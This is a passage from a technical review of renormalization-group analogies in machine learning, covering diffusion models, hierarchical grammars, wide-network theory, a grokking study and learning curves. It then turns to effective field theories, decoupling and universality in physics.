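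The procedure reintroduces locality when it goes beyond this first estimate. Removing a pattern generates new interactions such as φᵢ²φⱼ². To absorb these into g, Bradde and Bialek assume that φᵢ varies slowly with its index i, which makes sense if neighbouring indices belong to similar variables. An arbitrary list of stocks has no such order. Their claim to have completely freed renormalization from assumptions of locality, at least for weak interactions, is therefore too strong.

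Nemenman also objects to the starting point. The model includes each variable's interaction with itself, φᵢ⁴, but without locality there is no reason to exclude φᵢφⱼφₖφₗ for any four variables. A hundred variables have a hundred self-interactions and about 3.9 million groups of four. Many small couplings among these groups could add up to a large effect, and one would not see this from the spectrum alone. PCA therefore gives a genuine flow, with relevant and irrelevant directions, only when the data are nearly Gaussian and one has already restricted their interactions. For other data, it gives an ordering along which one can watch the distribution change.

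Another way to replace distance is to treat strongly correlated variables as neighbours. Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2018), in *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons*, did this with cells in the mouse hippocampus, which can connect across much of the recorded region. They added together the activities of the most strongly correlated pair of cells, then did the same with the remaining cells, pair by pair. This halved the number of variables, and they repeated the procedure on the sums. The distributions approached a fixed non-Gaussian shape, with signs of power laws over a hundredfold range of group sizes.

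Meshulam and colleagues stress that the grouping itself is the less interesting result. PCA and clustering are used to find the best reduced set of variables, whereas renormalization tracks how the distribution of the remaining variables changes as the cutoff moves. If the distribution keeps the same shape, that is evidence of self-similarity, but it does not show which interactions produced it.

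### Noise level in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise a little at a time. A network learns to do this by training on pictures hidden by increasing amounts of noise. Greenspan and colleagues regard diffusion as one of the clearest examples of renormalization-like behaviour in AI. As the noise increases, textures and edges disappear before the overall composition does.

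The spectrum of photographs explains this order. Suppose a wave with wave number k has variance A/k², and the noise adds the same variance σ² to every wave. The noise then dominates all waves with k above √A/σ. Doubling σ doubles the shortest wavelength that remains clearly visible, so the noise level acts as a movable cutoff. The order depends on the data, however, and in an antiferromagnet, where the shortest waves vary most, the same noise would hide the long waves first.

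Renormalization is formally linked to diffusion models because an exact RG flow can be written as a diffusion process, as Cotler and Rezchikov pointed out in 2023. Each small step in either process slightly shrinks the amplitude of every wave and adds a little Gaussian noise. Image diffusion usually does this at the same rate for all wavelengths, but an exact RG flow does it faster for short waves, which turn into featureless noise while long ones are still almost intact. A network trained to reverse the RG flow learns to put back fine detail that fits the coarse configuration.

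*Renormalization Group Flow Matching for Scalable Local Generative Modeling* (2026) applies the idea to flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network learns to move samples along a continuous path from noise to data. An exact RG flow supplies the path. The method also rescales the lattice along the way to keep the characteristic length at about one lattice spacing. The network therefore needs only a small neighbourhood as input at each stage, but the stages together can build correlations over much longer distances than any one of them covers.

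Diffusion is a renormalization flow in the full sense when its rates depend on wavelength and the data are fields with positions. One can then ask which couplings grow along the flow. Standard image diffusion fits the description less well. Greenspan and colleagues describe it as a trained, approximately reversible process on samples, and its training does not track couplings or search for a fixed point.

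In forward-backward experiments, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart added noise to a picture up to a chosen level and then had a diffusion model remove it. After a little noise, the model returns nearly the same picture with some details changed. Beyond a threshold, the probability of recovering the original class, such as the kind of animal, drops abruptly. Low-level features change gradually over the whole range of noise levels, and some can survive in a picture that now belongs to another class.

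This last result fits poorly with the idea that noise removes features in order from fine to coarse. The class is the most abstract feature of the picture, so by that idea it should disappear last. Noise level orders features well by wavelength, but class isn't defined by wavelength. Sclocchi and his co-authors derived the threshold from a model in which abstraction means depth in a grammar.

### Depth in a grammar

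The random hierarchy model, which Cagnetta and colleagues introduced in 2023, generates data by repeated substitution. It replaces a class label with a string of s symbols, then replaces each of those with s symbols of the next level, and so on for L levels. As Greenspan and colleagues describe it, each level has v possible symbols, and each symbol has m alternative replacements, called synonyms, which are chosen at random when the grammar is set up and then stay fixed. No string can come from two different symbols.

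A small grammar with two levels, each replacing a symbol with a pair of symbols, shows what a learner has to do. At the first level, class 1 becomes AB or CA, and class 2 becomes BC or AC. At the second, A becomes xy or zx, B becomes yy or xz, and C becomes zz or yx. Class 1 can therefore produce xyyy through AB or yxzx through CA. Each class has eight possible strings.

| First two letters | Symbol they stand for | Share of examples in class 1 |
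|---|---|---|
| xy or zx | A | 50% |
| yy or xz | B | 0% |
| zz or yx | C | 100% |

A learner can classify a string using only the symbols its pairs stand for. It can therefore treat xy and zx as equal when they stand for the same symbol, although they have no letter in common at either position. Averaging neighbours would instead group xy with yx, which stand for different symbols. These pairs contain the same letters, so their averages are identical whatever numbers represent the letters. Block averaging relies on similar values having similar consequences, while synonyms can be merged by their consequences alone, even if they look entirely different.

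The last column of the table shows how a network can discover synonyms from labelled examples. Within any given class, synonyms are equally common, so pairs with the same class statistics probably stand for the same symbol. Once a layer maps synonyms to the same representation, the problem left for the next layer is similar but has one level fewer.

Cagnetta and colleagues found that the number of training examples a deep network needs grows as

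P* ≈ n_c m^L

where n_c is the number of classes. A counting argument explains the formula when n_c equals v. A particular string appears at a particular position in about one of every mv examples. Each further level of the grammar dilutes the square of its correlation with the class by a factor of about m, and the number of occurrences needed to detect a correlation is inversely proportional to that square. Multiplying mv by m^(L−1) gives the result. With eight classes, eight symbols per level, eight synonyms, pairs and three levels, the formula gives 4,096 examples, while the grammar can produce about 16.8 million different strings. Cagnetta and colleagues also found that the network's internal representation stops responding to exchanges of synonyms at about this number of examples.

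The saving depends on the correlations. If the rules made every pair equally common in every class, counting pairs would not help identify synonyms, and a learner would have to consider longer strings at once. The grammar replaces only the averaging and keeps much of the locality, since it fixes in advance which letters belong to the same block.

A noisy string turns this hierarchy into a flow. Suppose there are 16 symbols at each level, each with four synonymous pairs, and that noise leaves a probability p for the correct symbol at every position, with the rest spread evenly over the other 15. Both symbols of a pair are then correct with probability p², and each of the 255 other pairs has an average weight of q = (1 − p²)/255. Only 64 pairs are grammatical, and three of the wrong ones are synonyms of the right one. Averaging the weights over random grammars gives the approximate probability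 of the correct symbol one level up:

p′ = (p² + 3q) / (p² + 63q)

| p at the bottom | One level up | Three levels up | Six levels up | Ten levels up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 15% | 9% | 6% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 30% | 32% | 39% | 63% | 95% |

Two fixed points, at 6.25 per cent (pure guessing) and 100 per cent, attract nearby values. An unstable fixed point lies between them at 25 per cent, where each level multiplies a small deviation by 1.36. This growth makes the deviation a relevant direction in the technical sense. A small change in noise hardly affects the symbols near the bottom but determines whether one can recover the class at the top. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart reported this pattern.

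The threshold depends on how redundant the grammar is. If each symbol has only one replacement, guesses that are only slightly better than chance at the bottom of the tree approach certainty towards the top. If all 256 pairs are grammatical, a misread pair can't be detected as an error, and even a little noise makes the class impossible to recover in a deep enough tree.

Depth in a grammar therefore gives a real flow, in which a reader's uncertainty about the symbols changes instead of the couplings of a Hamiltonian. This flow requires a grammar in which every branch has the same length, every string has one interpretation, and all replacements are equally likely. Ordinary sentences have none of these properties, and photographs have no known grammar.

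### Context length and tokens in text

In text, one can at least measure how much distant words help predict the next one. Claude Shannon did this around 1950 by asking people to guess the next letter of a passage. Researchers now use language models to do the same over much greater distances. The code length h(C) is the average number of bits needed to encode the next symbol given the previous C symbols. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that in many English texts h(C) keeps falling until C reaches at least about 10,000 characters. During training, the code length changes differently for short and long contexts, which suggests that models learn long-range structure only gradually.

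Long-range structure need not be the same at every scale, and Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, tested whether it is. They consider the saving from extending the context from C₁ to C₂, which is h(C₁) − h(C₂). Text is self-similar in their sense if stretching both lengths by the same factor only multiplies the saving by a constant. Since savings over successive ranges add up, this requirement leaves little freedom:

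h(C₁) − h(C₂) = K (C₁^(−η) − C₂^(−η))

In the limiting case η = 0, every doubling of the context saves the same amount per character. For η between 0 and 1, the information that one stretch of C characters carries about the next grows as C^β, with β = 1 − η. Lufkin and colleagues cite an estimate by Chen and co-workers that β is between about 0.57 and 0.76 for sequences of up to a few thousand characters. If the text is self-similar, each doubling then saves between 74 and 85 per cent as much per character as the one before. An older argument by Bialek and colleagues implies that no model with a fixed, finite number of parameters can fully describe a source with such power-law growth.

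Lufkin and colleagues tested this on four models from the Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They gave each model only C bytes from a long document and scored its predictions for the next 32 tokens. The savings for different pairs of lengths fell on a common curve over the whole range they measured, with η above zero. They acknowledge that a model's saving in code length need not equal the true mutual information or even bound it. Agreement between the two model families reduces that worry, but both might miss the same structure.

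One would expect a power law in context length near a fixed point, but the test involves no coarse-graining. Nobody has replaced the text with a shorter one and calculated new couplings, so η describes how information is spread over distance but does not show which features are relevant or irrelevant. Lufkin and colleagues infer that the process generating text has a similar form at all measured scales. Random grammars are one candidate for such a process. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, derives how predictability depends on context length for a large family of them. The family also has a sharp transition below which a few preferred rules dominate. Greenspan and colleagues describe a related result for the random hierarchy model, in which a limited training set gives the learner an effective context window because correlations beyond a certain distance are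 too weak to detect.

In *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, Berman and Stapleton (2026) use a different scale, the size of the units in a language model's input. Byte-pair encoding starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, so "t" and "h" might become "th" and later part of "the". Berman and Stapleton compare the number of merges to the scale in renormalization. As the number of merges increased, token frequencies came closer to Zipf's law, under which the n-th most common token is about 1/n times as frequent as the most common one. Neighbouring tokens also became less dependent on each other.

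The approach to Zipf's law resembles a flow towards a fixed point, but it reveals little about language, because random text follows almost the same law. Berman and Stapleton quote a known result that when all V characters are equally probable, word frequencies fall as a power of rank with exponent ln(V+1)/ln V. For 26 letters this is 1.01, close to Zipf's exponent of 1. Merging also discards nothing, because splitting the tokens again recovers the original text. It moves the dependencies between characters into the tokens, much as a reversible network sorts variables without losing them. The result is an ordering by size, in which "car" and "automobile" remain separate tokens however many merges one performs. A grammar-like step would have to treat the two words as equivalent, and it could find them only by comparing the contexts in which they occur.

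## Renormalization applied to the network's own width, depth and training data

The substitutes for length in the last section concern the data. Other researchers coarse-grain the theory of the network itself. In that theory, the couplings describe how the network's limited width, depth and training data make its parts depend on one another.

### Wide random networks as free fields

Before training, a network's weights are random. Suppose each layer has n units, and each weight has mean zero and variance C_W/n. Each unit then adds up n small random contributions, so its value is close to Gaussian when n is large. The network's outputs for any set of inputs are also close to jointly Gaussian, which makes the network approximately a Gaussian process. If the mean is zero, the kernel K(x, x′) describes the process completely by giving the average product of the outputs for inputs x and x′.

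The counterpart in physics is a free field. Its energy contains no products of more than two field values, so waves in the field do not affect one another. A higher-order term, such as φ⁴, makes the waves interact, and the distribution is no longer Gaussian.

Finite width adds such interactions because all the units in a layer receive the same signals from the layer below. If those signals happen to be large for one random choice of weights, every unit in the layer is likely to be far from zero, whether positive or negative. The units are uncorrelated, but their magnitudes vary together, which cannot happen if their joint distribution is Gaussian.

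One can calculate the effect exactly for a network with Gaussian weights, no biases, no nonlinear functions and C_W = 1. The fourth moment of a unit in layer L, divided by the square of its variance, is

3 (1 + 2/n)^(L−1)

A Gaussian has the value 3.

| Width n | Layer L | L/n | Fourth moment divided by squared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 3.3 |
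| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 8.1 |

The deviation from a Gaussian distribution depends almost entirely on the ratio of depth to width. A network with 1,000 units per layer is nearly Gaussian at layer 50 but far from it at layer 500. Passing a signal through more layers of the same width makes its distribution less Gaussian, unlike repeatedly adding independent random numbers, which makes a distribution more Gaussian.

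In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook based on research with Boris Hanin, Roberts and Yaida start with an infinitely wide network and then correct for finite width. The depth-to-width ratio controls the size of these corrections, and Roberts and Yaida use information theory to calculate an optimal ratio.

### From one layer to the next

Roberts and Yaida call the change in these distributions from layer to layer representation group flow, which has the same initials as the renormalization group. At infinite width, the flow for a single input needs only one number per layer, the average square K of the signals that enter the layer's units. It follows the recursion

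K′ = C_b + C_W ⟨σ(z)²⟩

where C_b is the variance of the biases, σ is the nonlinear function each unit applies, and the average is over a Gaussian variable z with variance K. Roberts and Yaida look for a fixed point K* of this recursion and examine small deviations from it, just as a physicist does with couplings. Each layer multiplies a small deviation by a constant factor χ.

For rectified linear units without biases, the average is K/2, so each layer multiplies K by C_W/2. With C_W = 1.8, the signal's average square falls to 0.5 per cent of its original value after 50 layers. With C_W = 2.2, it grows by a factor of 117, and only C_W = 2 preserves it. Roberts and Yaida call a network critical when χ equals one and the difference between two similar inputs also doesn't grow or shrink exponentially. Choosing C_W is therefore much like setting a magnet to its critical temperature.

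They extend the parallel to universality classes, which group nonlinear functions by how signals behave in a critical network. The hyperbolic tangent and the sine belong to the same class, in which K falls towards zero as a power of depth instead of exponentially. Some functions, such as the sigmoid, have no critical setting.

These classes describe how signals travel through networks with random weights. An engineer can use them to set up a deep network so that it can be trained, but they do not show which features of the data the network will learn.

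### Relative entropy across layers

Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2022), in *Towards quantifying information flows*, compared layers with renormalization steps by measuring how far each moves a distribution from its starting point. Their measure was relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a row of Ising spins, they compared the original distribution with the one after several decimations, treating the removed spins as independent coin tosses.

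With a coupling of 1, their formula gives 0.34 bits per original spin after one step, 0.45 after two and 0.47 after three. The value then hardly changes, because it has nearly reached its limit, which is the difference between the entropy of a fair coin toss (one bit) and the average entropy of a spin in the original row (0.53 bits, since its neighbours partly determine it).

Erdmenger and colleagues used networks with layers of 784 units for handwritten digits and 1,024 for small greyscale photographs, and approximated the distribution in each layer by a Gaussian. The relative entropy between the input layer and later layers rose steeply and then levelled off, which they describe as qualitatively identical to the behaviour of the Ising model.

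The details match less well. Stronger coupling raises the plateau in the Ising row, but increasing the variance parameter of the networks' weights from 1.5 to 3.5 raised it from 0.34 to 0.52 for the digits and lowered it from 0.60 to 0.36 for the photographs. The curves had the same general shape before and after training, so the shape is not a sign of learning. Erdmenger and colleagues also had to keep the width constant, because the calculated relative entropy could fall or become negative if successive layers got narrower.

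Relative entropy did not identify the critical point of either the two-dimensional Ising model or the networks. In the Ising model, if decimation is exact, the plateau depends only on the entropy per spin, which is continuous at the critical temperature. Any process that turns a structured distribution into a featureless one would produce a similar curve, so the resemblance between the Ising and network curves is weak evidence that layers perform renormalization.

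Erdmenger and colleagues call the analogy structural and say it holds for any hierarchical model of this kind. They argue it cannot explain how networks learn, because training changes the couplings, whereas in renormalization the requirement to preserve the partition function determines them.

### Blocks of neurons in a grokking network

A better test would follow couplings between parts of a trained network. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, a preprint from October 2026, attempts this for grokking, the delayed jump from memorizing examples to handling new ones. Its network has one hidden layer of 500 neurons and learns to add two numbers modulo 97, as on a clock with 97 hours, by training on half of the 9,409 possible pairs. In 30 runs, accuracy on the other half reached 99 per cent between epochs 170 and 182, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The average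 accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145, which the researchers treat as the critical point. They use training time as the counterpart of temperature and the strength of the penalty on large weights as the counterpart of a magnetic field.

The "spin" of a neuron is the sum of its squared weights. The coupling between two neurons is the second derivative of the training error with respect to their spins. This coupling is large when both neurons respond to the same examples and have similar effects on the output.

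Hidden neurons have no positions, so the researchers arrange them in a row with strongly coupled neurons close together. They then merge adjacent pairs into blocks. The spin of a block is the average of its two neurons' spins, and the coupling between two blocks is the sum of the four couplings between their neurons. The researchers summarize the couplings before and after this step with two numbers, the average strength between nearest neighbours and the average strength between second neighbours.

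The researchers fitted a linear rule for this change to 65 combinations of training time and weight penalty. The rule multiplies deviations in one direction by 1.57 and those in another by −1.62. The growth exponents are the base-2 logarithms of these factors, ignoring the minus sign. They are 0.65 and 0.69, and because both are positive, both directions are relevant. Standard formulas then give five predicted critical exponents. Measurements of the same exponents from the training runs differed from the predictions by 1.2 to 9.7 per cent.

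The spatial order behind this agreement is weak. The average coupling over the nearest fortieth of the range of distances is only 2.1 times the average over the farthest fortieth, whereas distant spins in the basic Ising model have no direct coupling. The researchers point out that coupling does not vary with distance when they put the neurons in random order. But they used the couplings to construct the original order, so even a matrix of random couplings would tend to show some decline with distance if ordered the same way. Ordering such a matrix would be a more informative control.

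Even a convincing spatial order would not determine the exponents, because they also depend on how a block's spin is defined. The study uses the average of two spins, but their sum would be just as natural, since the study measures the whole network's state by the sum of all the spins. With sums, every block coupling is a quarter as large, and the growth factors become 0.39 and −0.40. Both directions are then irrelevant, and the exponents are −1.35 and −1.31 instead of 0.65 and 0.69.

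In an Ising model, block spins must take the values +1 and −1, so their scale cannot be chosen freely. For spins that can take any value, physicists choose the scale so that the flow has a fixed point. The grokking study performs one blocking step and does not show that epoch 145 corresponds to a fixed point. Away from a fixed point, growth factors can change from one step to the next, so their logarithms are not critical exponents in the usual sense.

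The fit is also less secure than one would expect from 65 data points, because it gives most of them almost no weight. The weights add up to about 1.6 full points. The points lie mainly along one of the two directions, so they give little information about growth in the other. The minus sign means that a deviation would reverse direction at every step. The researchers attribute this to reducing the couplings to two numbers, not to anything in the network.

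The direct measurements also leave the researchers some choice. Three of them use different ranges of epochs, and one range begins 24 per cent beyond the supposed critical point. The researchers measured the exponent ν by varying the modulus of the addition task, but the blocking step reduces the number of neurons, so they have to assume that the modulus and the number of neurons play the same role as measures of size.

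Grouping neurons by their couplings may still be a useful way to describe grokking, but it does not justify these exponents. Their agreement with the direct measurements could result partly from choices made in both the calculation and the measurements.

### Learning curves for data with a power-law spectrum

Coarse-graining the network's output avoids the problem of placing neurons in space. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* breaks the output into independent patterns over the inputs and removes those with the least variance first, much as Bradde and Bialek did with data. It then rescales what remains to show which couplings grow.

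The calculation starts with an infinitely wide network, trained with added noise and a penalty on large weights. The kernel gives the variance λ_k of each pattern before training, numbered from the largest down. The researchers assume that these variances fall as a power of k, and that so do the squared amounts y_k² of each pattern in the correct answers:

λ_k ∝ k^−(1+α), y_k² ∝ k^−(1+β)

After training on P examples with noise strength κ, the network has on average learned a fraction

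λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P)

of pattern k. It learns patterns with λ_k well above κ/P almost completely and hardly learns those well below it. The boundary between them lies at a value of k proportional to (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)). With α = 0.2, ten times as much data moves it to a pattern number 6.8 times as high.

A renormalization step removes the highest-numbered patterns, renumbers the rest to fill the original range, and rescales their amounts. The ratio P/κ grows under this step, so it is relevant. The flow continues until it has removed every pattern the network cannot learn and the cutoff reaches the boundary.

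Finite width, or a fourth-power term in the training error, adds an interaction of strength U:

P U [ Σ (f_k − y_k)² ]²

where f_k is the amount of pattern k in the network's output. In the case to which the paper gives most attention, β = 1 + α, the interaction does not have one growth exponent. It has a range from 1 + 2α to 2 + 2α, which the researchers call a scaling interval. The sum matches each pattern with itself, and the patterns have whole-number labels that do not stretch smoothly when one renumbers them. The resulting growth factor depends on whether a calculation uses a pattern's average error or its random fluctuations.

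For α = 0.2, the interval runs from 1.4 to 2.4. Both ends are above zero, so the interaction is relevant in every calculation. The researchers find that interactions are typically relevant, and can be irrelevant only if they contain inverse powers of the variances λ_k, which give more weight to the weakest patterns.

The interaction nevertheless matters less as the amount of data increases, because more data makes more patterns learnable. The flow then reaches the boundary sooner, and the interaction grows less. In the limit of unlimited data, networks with different values of U behave like the same Gaussian process. This differs from universality in magnets, where irrelevant differences shrink as coarse-graining continues. Here the differences grow during coarse-graining, but larger datasets require less of it.

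The theory predicts how quickly the error falls. In the Gaussian limit, the error has two main parts:

- The part due to patterns that the network has not learned falls as P^(−β/(1+α)).
- The part due to random variation between trained networks falls as P^(−α/(1+α)).

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, as in the paper's simulations, ten times as much data reduces the first part by 44 per cent and the second by 32 per cent. The interaction changes both parts by fractions that also shrink as powers of P, the slower as P^(−1/6). Reducing that slower correction to a tenth takes a million times as much data, so the researchers warn that departures from the Gaussian curve may be significant for any realistic dataset.

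In simulations with U = 0.05, their theory predicted the average error in each pattern better than the Gaussian theory or a simple first-order correction did. Its predictions were least accurate near the boundary between learnable and unlearnable patterns. They also used the flow to adjust a system trained on 500 examples so that, on the patterns the two had in common, its errors matched those of a system trained on 1,000.

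These successes depend on a strong penalty on large weights. The penalty allows an approximation in which training error equals error on new data, so the theory cannot describe overfitting. The simulations also use idealized data that follow the assumed power laws. The researchers leave a quantitative comparison with practical networks to later work.

Compared with ordinary renormalization, the flow lacks several things:

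- Its equations depend on how much coarse-graining has already taken place, not only on the current couplings. It therefore has no ordinary counterpart of the Wilson–Fisher fixed point, the one with a nonzero interaction that governs the critical point of a three-dimensional Ising magnet.
- The interaction connects every pattern with every other, so it is not local.
- The exponents α and β are assumptions about the data and the network, and the flow does not explain their values.

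The lack of locality supports Erbin and colleagues' point that one cannot count powers of length in a network as physicists do in ordinary space.

### Equal learning curves from different patterns

Even if networks of different widths approach the same learning curve, the theory gives no reason to think they have learned the same abstractions. The common limit is a Gaussian process, and Roberts and Yaida equate an infinitely wide network with one that has no hidden layers. In this limit, the hidden layers do not develop new representations of the data during training. The networks become alike because their width matters less, and the remaining kernel depends on the network's design as well as on the data.

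The learning curve also depends only on the variances λ_k and the amounts y_k, not on what the patterns represent. Suppose the correct answers contain equal amounts of two patterns, one based on shape and the other on texture. Network A has a variance of 1 for shape and 0.1 for texture, and network B has the reverse. When κ/P is 0.1, A has learned 91 per cent of the shape pattern and 50 per cent of the texture pattern, and these percentages are swapped for B. The two networks have the same average error for every amount of data, so we could not tell from their learning curves which one relied more on shape.

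## Why some large-scale laws do not depend on small-scale detail

Two networks can have the same learning curve even if one relies on shape and the other on texture. Many physical systems also follow the same large-scale law despite having different parts. Water and air, for instance, follow the same equation of flow. Enrico Fermi's 1930s theory of radioactive beta decay worked well for decades before anyone observed the particle that mediates it. Renormalization explains much of why such laws don't depend on small-scale detail, and it also shows where to expect exceptions.

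### Building an effective field theory

An effective field theory (EFT) is valid only at length scales larger than a stated cutoff. Particle physicists usually give the cutoff as an energy, Λ, because probing shorter distances takes higher energies. To build an EFT, they choose the variables that matter below Λ and the symmetries the theory must respect. They write down every term those symmetries allow, order the terms by powers of E/Λ, where E is the energy of the process, and keep as many as they need for the precision they want.

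*Introduction to Effective Field Theories* (Manohar, 2018) gives the scattering of light by atoms as an example. The variables are the electromagnetic field and the atoms, treated as points. An atom is electrically neutral and has no preferred direction, so its energy in a weak field can include a term proportional to the square of the field but not one proportional to the field itself. The coefficient of the squared term is roughly the volume of an atom. This term implies that the scattered power grows as the fourth power of the light's frequency. Blue light with a wavelength of 450 nanometres therefore scatters 4.4 times as strongly as red light at 650 nanometres, which is why the sky is blue. The ratio does not depend on how many electrons the atom has or how they move.

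The next terms contain higher powers of the frequency. Their size relative to the leading term is about the square of the ratio of the photon's energy to the energy needed to excite the atom. For blue light and an excitation energy of 10 electronvolts, this is about 8 per cent.

In particle physics, the terms in a theory can often be ranked by their units. *A Problem of Scale* (Ruetsche, 2025) explains that physicists express every quantity as a power of energy. A simple field φ counts as one power, and each term in the theory must come to four, so a φ⁶ term needs a coefficient with units of one over energy squared. If the missing physics begins at an energy Λ, called the cutoff, a reasonable guess for that coefficient is 1/Λ², which makes the term's effects at energy E of order (E/Λ)². At a tenth of the cutoff, φ⁶ contributes about 1 per cent and φ⁸ about 0.01 per cent. A calculation that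 must be accurate to 0.1 per cent therefore has to include φ⁶ but can omit φ⁸. Although the theory has infinitely many terms, any given precision requires only a finite number of them.

This counting gives estimates, and real theories may need a more careful version. *Analysis of General Power Counting Rules in Effective Field Theory* (2016) combines powers of Λ with powers of 4π and finds that in Fermi's theory the rules also depend on which kinds of particles take part.

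Physicists must still find values for the coefficients. If they know the finer theory, they calculate the same low-energy predictions in both theories and adjust the coefficients until the results agree, a procedure called matching. If they don't know it, they measure the coefficients. *The Standard Model as an Effective Field Theory* (2017) stresses that physicists should keep all the terms that the symmetries allow. If they omit some, they are making an assumption about the unknown physics, and their conclusions hold only if that assumption is right.

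A simplified version of one of its examples shows what a heavy variable leaves behind. Let S be a heavy field with mass M, and let X stand for some combination of light fields. The part of the energy that involves S is

½M²S² + aSX

At low energies, S settles at the value that minimizes this expression, S = −aX/M². Substituting it back leaves

−a²X²/(2M²)

Once the heavy field is removed, the light fields interact with one another, much as the surviving spins do after decimation. Corrections from the motion of S are smaller by powers of E/M.

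### The decoupling theorem

In 1975 Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved that, under certain conditions, heavy particles affect low-energy physics almost entirely by changing the values of the couplings and the normalization of the fields in the theory of the light particles. They studied massless force-carrying particles that interact with heavy matter particles. Their theorem covers processes in which all the incoming and outgoing particles are light and have energies E far below the heavy mass M. The heavy particles' other effects shrink as a power of E/M. Couplings measured at low energy already include the changes the heavy particles make to them, so an experimenter doesn't need to know that the heavy particles exist.

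The strength of the electric coupling, for example, varies slightly with energy, and every charged particle contributes to the variation. According to the formulas in *The Standard Model as an Effective Field Theory*, a particle's contribution at an energy of a tenth of its mass is about 1/500 of its contribution far above its mass. This result depends on how one defines the coupling. In the scheme that most particle physicists use, the formula for the variation does not show decoupling, so they have to remove the heavy particle by hand. Measurable predictions do not depend on the choice of scheme.

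The theorem has several conditions. *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) lists three:

- The original theory must be complete and renormalizable, which means that a finite number of measured parameters is enough to remove the infinities from its predictions.
- The heavy and light masses must be well separated.
- The energies must be small compared with the heavy masses.

*TASI-2013 Lectures on Flavor Physics* (2015) adds that it must be possible to increase the heavy mass without changing the couplings. *Indirect CP-Violation in the Neutral Kaon System Beyond Leading Logarithms* states that the theory must also remain renormalizable without the heavy particle.

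The top quark violates the last two of these requirements. Its mass comes from its coupling to the Higgs field, so a heavier top quark would also couple to that field more strongly. Removing the top quark also breaks up the pair it forms with the bottom quark, which the symmetry of the weak force requires. *The Standard Model as an Effective Field Theory* gives a formula for the top quark's effect on the relative strength of two kinds of weak interaction, those that transfer electric charge and those that do not. For the measured mass of about 173 GeV, the formula gives a shift of about 0.9 per cent. (A GeV, or billion electronvolts, is slightly more than the mass of a proton.) Doubling the mass would roughly quadruple the shift.

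*Low-Energy Manifestations of Heavy Particles* (1978) argued that decoupling is incomplete in theories with broken symmetries. Because of this, physicists could estimate the top quark's mass from precise measurements at lower energies before they discovered the quark in 1995.

### Muon decay without the W boson

A muon is a heavier relative of the electron. It lives for about 2.2 microseconds and usually decays into an electron and two neutrinos. In the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, the muon turns into a neutrino by emitting a W boson, which then produces the other two particles. Fermi's theory leaves out the W and lets all four particles meet at a point. Apart from small corrections, the decay rate is

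1/τ = G_F² m_μ⁵ / (192π³)

where τ is the lifetime, m_μ the muon's mass and G_F the Fermi constant, which sets the strength of the interaction.

Expanding the W's contribution in powers of energy shows what the simpler theory omits. Exchanging a W contributes a factor of

g² / (M_W² − q²) = (g²/M_W²) (1 + q²/M_W² + …)

to the amplitude, the quantity whose square gives the rate. Here g is the coupling of the weak force and q² is the square of the energy and momentum that the W carries, combined as in relativity. Fermi's theory keeps the first term, and G_F is proportional to g²/M_W². Squaring the amplitude doubles the correction. Since q² averages 0.3 m_μ² over the possible decays, the rate increases by a factor of

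1 + (3/5)(m_μ/M_W)²

The muon's mass is 0.106 GeV and the W boson's is 80.4 GeV. In *Contributions of the W-boson propagator to muon and tau leptonic decay rates*, Ferroglia, Greub and colleagues (2013) calculate a correction of 1.04 parts per million to the muon's decay rate, which shortens its lifetime by about 2.3 picoseconds.

Measurements have only just reached this precision. *Mulan* (Carey, Gorringe and Hertzog, 2021) reviews an experiment at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland that recorded 1.6 trillion muon decays and measured a lifetime of 2,196,980.3 ± 2.2 picoseconds, an uncertainty of 1.0 part per million. Even a perfect detector would need about a trillion decays to reach it, because the statistical uncertainty falls as one over the square root of the number of decays.

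Although the sizes agree, this experiment does not test Fermi's theory, because physicists define G_F from the muon lifetime, and a small change in G_F would absorb the W's correction to the rate. To see the correction, they need a second observable. The tau, a still heavier relative of the electron, has a correction of 293 parts per million, but Ferroglia and colleagues point out that, when they wrote, the uncertainty in its lifetime was more than ten times too large to reveal this. The distribution of the electron's energy and direction is another possible observable. The W changes different parts of it by different amounts, as *Leptonic μ- and τ-decays* shows, so no single adjustment of G_F can reproduce the whole effect.

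Many different small-scale theories would give the same G_F. If the W's mass and coupling were both twice as large, g²/M_W² would be unchanged and Fermi's theory would work just as well. Only the correction would differ, falling from 1.04 to 0.26 parts per million. A physicist who could measure the lifetime only to one part in a thousand could not distinguish the two possibilities.

Fermi's interaction is irrelevant in the technical sense, because its coefficient has units of one over energy squared and its effects shrink at low energies. Yet muon decay depends on it entirely, because no relevant or marginal interaction in the low-energy theory lets a muon decay. An effect's relative size therefore matters less when the other effects cannot produce the observable.

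### Universality in fluids and magnets

Decoupling depends on a gap between heavy and light masses, but a system at its critical point has no such gap, because it fluctuates at every length scale. Its large-scale behaviour can still be insensitive to small-scale detail, since coarse-graining shrinks any differences that involve only irrelevant couplings.

In a sealed container at the right pressure, water and its vapour become indistinguishable at a critical temperature of about 647 kelvin. Carbon dioxide has a critical temperature of about 304 kelvin. In both, the difference in density between liquid and vapour disappears as

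(T_c − T)^β

where T_c is the critical temperature and β is about 0.33. Manganese fluoride, an antiferromagnet whose spins point along a single axis, loses its magnetic order at about 67 kelvin with nearly the same exponent. One can see why by dividing a fluid into small cells and calling each cell full or empty, which gives it two-valued variables like the spins of a magnet. The three-dimensional Ising model has β = 0.326.

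A system's universality class does depend on some details, namely the dimension of space, the symmetry of the variables and how quickly interactions weaken with distance. For example, β is 1/8 in the two-dimensional Ising model and about 0.37 in three-dimensional magnets whose spins can point in any direction. The chemical composition of a fluid changes its critical temperature and the overall size of the density difference, but not β.

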